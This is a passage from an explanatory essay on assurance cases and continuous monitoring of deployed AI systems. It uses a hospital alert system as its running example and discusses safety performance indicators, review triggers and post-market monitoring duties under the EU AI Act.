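Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. Hawkins wants developers to look for doubts each time they add a layer to the argument, because by the final review they will want to defend the design. Independent reviewers then look for what the developers missed. Hawkins also recommends keeping a record of the doubts the team has answered, so that readers can judge the answers.

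*Assurance 2.0* (2020) adds a test of how far each piece of evidence would also support the opposite claim. In an invented example, nurses acknowledge over 90% of alerts on screen in nine out of ten wards that respond well, but also in eight out of ten wards that respond badly. An assessor who starts at 50% confidence that a ward responds well should move only to 53% on seeing such a figure (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8)). If the figure for bedside meetings exceeds 90% in eight out of ten good wards but only one out of ten bad ones, the same assessor should move to 89% on seeing it. A high figure can therefore be almost worthless as evidence when bad wards reach it nearly as often as good ones.

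### Whether a broad verdict can be wrong

A critic could object that "the alert is acceptable" is too vague to be proved wrong. If a patient dies after a missed alert, the hospital can reply that no system is perfect. A bias audit's impact ratio covers less, but anyone with the data can check whether it is correct.

This is a fair objection to many broad assessments, and the remedy is to state in advance what would refute each claim. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires "safety performance indicators" for this purpose. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that each indicator consists of a measurement and a threshold tied to one claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false. The standard also requires indicators that give warning before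 anyone is hurt.

The hospital could publish this table with its verdict:

| Sub-claim | Refuted if | Early warning | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The software catches under 20% of deteriorations over six months | The mix of patients changes | Physician in charge of the alert |
| Response | Meetings follow under 90% of alerts, by day or by night, over three months | Muted alerts double in a week | Head of nursing |
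| Checks | Nurses check patients without an alert less often than before | More late entries in the records | Ward manager |
| Workload | An alert delays medicines by more than 15 minutes | More alerts per nurse | Ward manager |
| Control | A drill takes more than ten minutes | Trained staff leave | Software manager |

The hospital could still choose thresholds so lenient that nothing would breach them, but readers could now see that and object. More fundamentally, a claim can be false while its indicator stays within its threshold. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose additional indicators to show when the original ones are inadequate. If the alert contributes to a patient's death and no measurement has crossed its threshold, the table is inadequate and the hospital has to revise it.

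### Triggers for a review

Thresholds should allow for chance. Suppose staff respond on time to 92% of alerts in the long run. In a ward with 50 alerts a month, the monthly figure would fall below 90% by chance about one month in five. With 500 alerts a month, this would happen only about one month in 20. The smaller ward's managers would receive about two false alarms a year and may start to ignore them, as nurses do when alerts are often false. A small ward should therefore combine several months of data before declaring the claim false, but investigate at once if the figure falls below, say, 80%.

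Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, make this uncertainty central to their proposal for continuous auditing. They want auditors to estimate the risk that a system in use is breaking a stated limit, and to update the estimate as data arrive. Using categories from NIST, they list six things to monitor:

- whether the system still performs its task
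- whether the data feeds and other infrastructure work
- how people use and respond to the outputs
- safety and security
- compliance with the law
- wider effects on society

Continuous measurement has limits. It would not have settled the dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Vadlamani and colleagues recount that journalists found the software wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often, while the developer replied that it met a different definition of fairness.

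Someone also needs the authority to act on a breach. For self-driving cars, Ratiu and colleagues describe responses that range from lower speeds to taking the whole fleet off the road. Basir similarly proposes triggers that pass a problem to a higher authority or return the system to an earlier version. On a ward, if only a committee that meets monthly can change the procedure, a breach may go unaddressed for weeks. The senior nurse on duty should be able to order extra checks immediately, and the committee can review the decision later.

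These proposals have had little field testing. Vadlamani and colleagues call theirs a "blue-sky vision". Basir's worked examples, such as a loan system and a city's information service, are illustrations rather than results from use. Ratiu and colleagues call their argument initial work and say the difficulties of using safety indicators on a large scale are not well studied. Kim and colleagues' two pilots did not follow either system over time. Hospitals can borrow the ideas but should check whether each trigger leads anyone to act.

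### Changes that void a conclusion

For some changes, the team should reopen the case without waiting for an indicator to move. Hawkins recommends finding the parts of the argument that a change affects directly, then tracing what depends on them. A team that decides the case still holds should write down why and let someone review that decision.

| Change | Conclusions that lapse until someone checks them |
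|---|---|
| The vendor updates the model | Detection and Workload, and also Response if the number of alerts rises |
| New users, such as temporary nurses | Response, Checks and Workload |
| New patients, such as children | All except Control |
| Fewer staff at night | Response, Checks and Workload |
| A new purpose, such as deciding who gets an intensive-care bed | All, because the top claim was about a different use |

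A periodic review is still necessary, because change can also be gradual, as it was in Barcelona's shortlisting rates.

### Article 72 and the data that vendors lack

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires vendors of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. Vendors must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on how each system performs throughout its life, and must use the data to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Under the 2026 amendment, the European Commission must publish guidance on the plan, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The template for the plan will be voluntary, according to a Commission text in EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

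Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) lists the monitoring duty as in force since 2 August 2026, but the requirements for listed uses such as hiring do not apply until 2 December 2027. Until then, vendors of systems for those uses will probably have little to check them against.

A larger problem is that the vendor has the duty while the deployer holds much of the data. The vendor of the hospital alert may know how many alerts its software sent, but the hospital knows whether a nurse came and what happened to the patient. Each hospital that uses Dora controls the data from the calls, and the developer only processes them on the hospital's behalf. Dora operates under British rules, but a vendor in the EU could easily be in the same position.

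The Act partly deals with this. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system according to the vendor's instructions and, where relevant, to inform the vendor. How much the vendor learns therefore depends on those instructions. If they cover only software faults, a hospital could follow them exactly and never mention that nurses mute the alarms. Article 72 exempts sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement agencies, so a vendor of police facial recognition may learn even less about how officers use its matches.

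Vendors have information that deployers need, too. If a fault affects one alert in 10,000, a hospital with 2,000 alerts a year would see it about once every five years. A vendor with 100 such hospitals could see it 20 times a year if the hospitals report it.

A contract can fill much of the gap. The hospital could send the vendor monthly counts of alerts, muted alerts, bedside meetings and missed deteriorations, without patients' names. In return, the vendor could give notice of every update and report faults found at other hospitals.

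According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), deployers also take on the vendor's duties when they put their own brand on another company's system, substantially modify it, or turn it to a new high-risk use. A hospital that began using the alert's scores for emergency triage, one of the Act's listed high-risk uses, could therefore need its own monitoring plan as well as a new assurance case.
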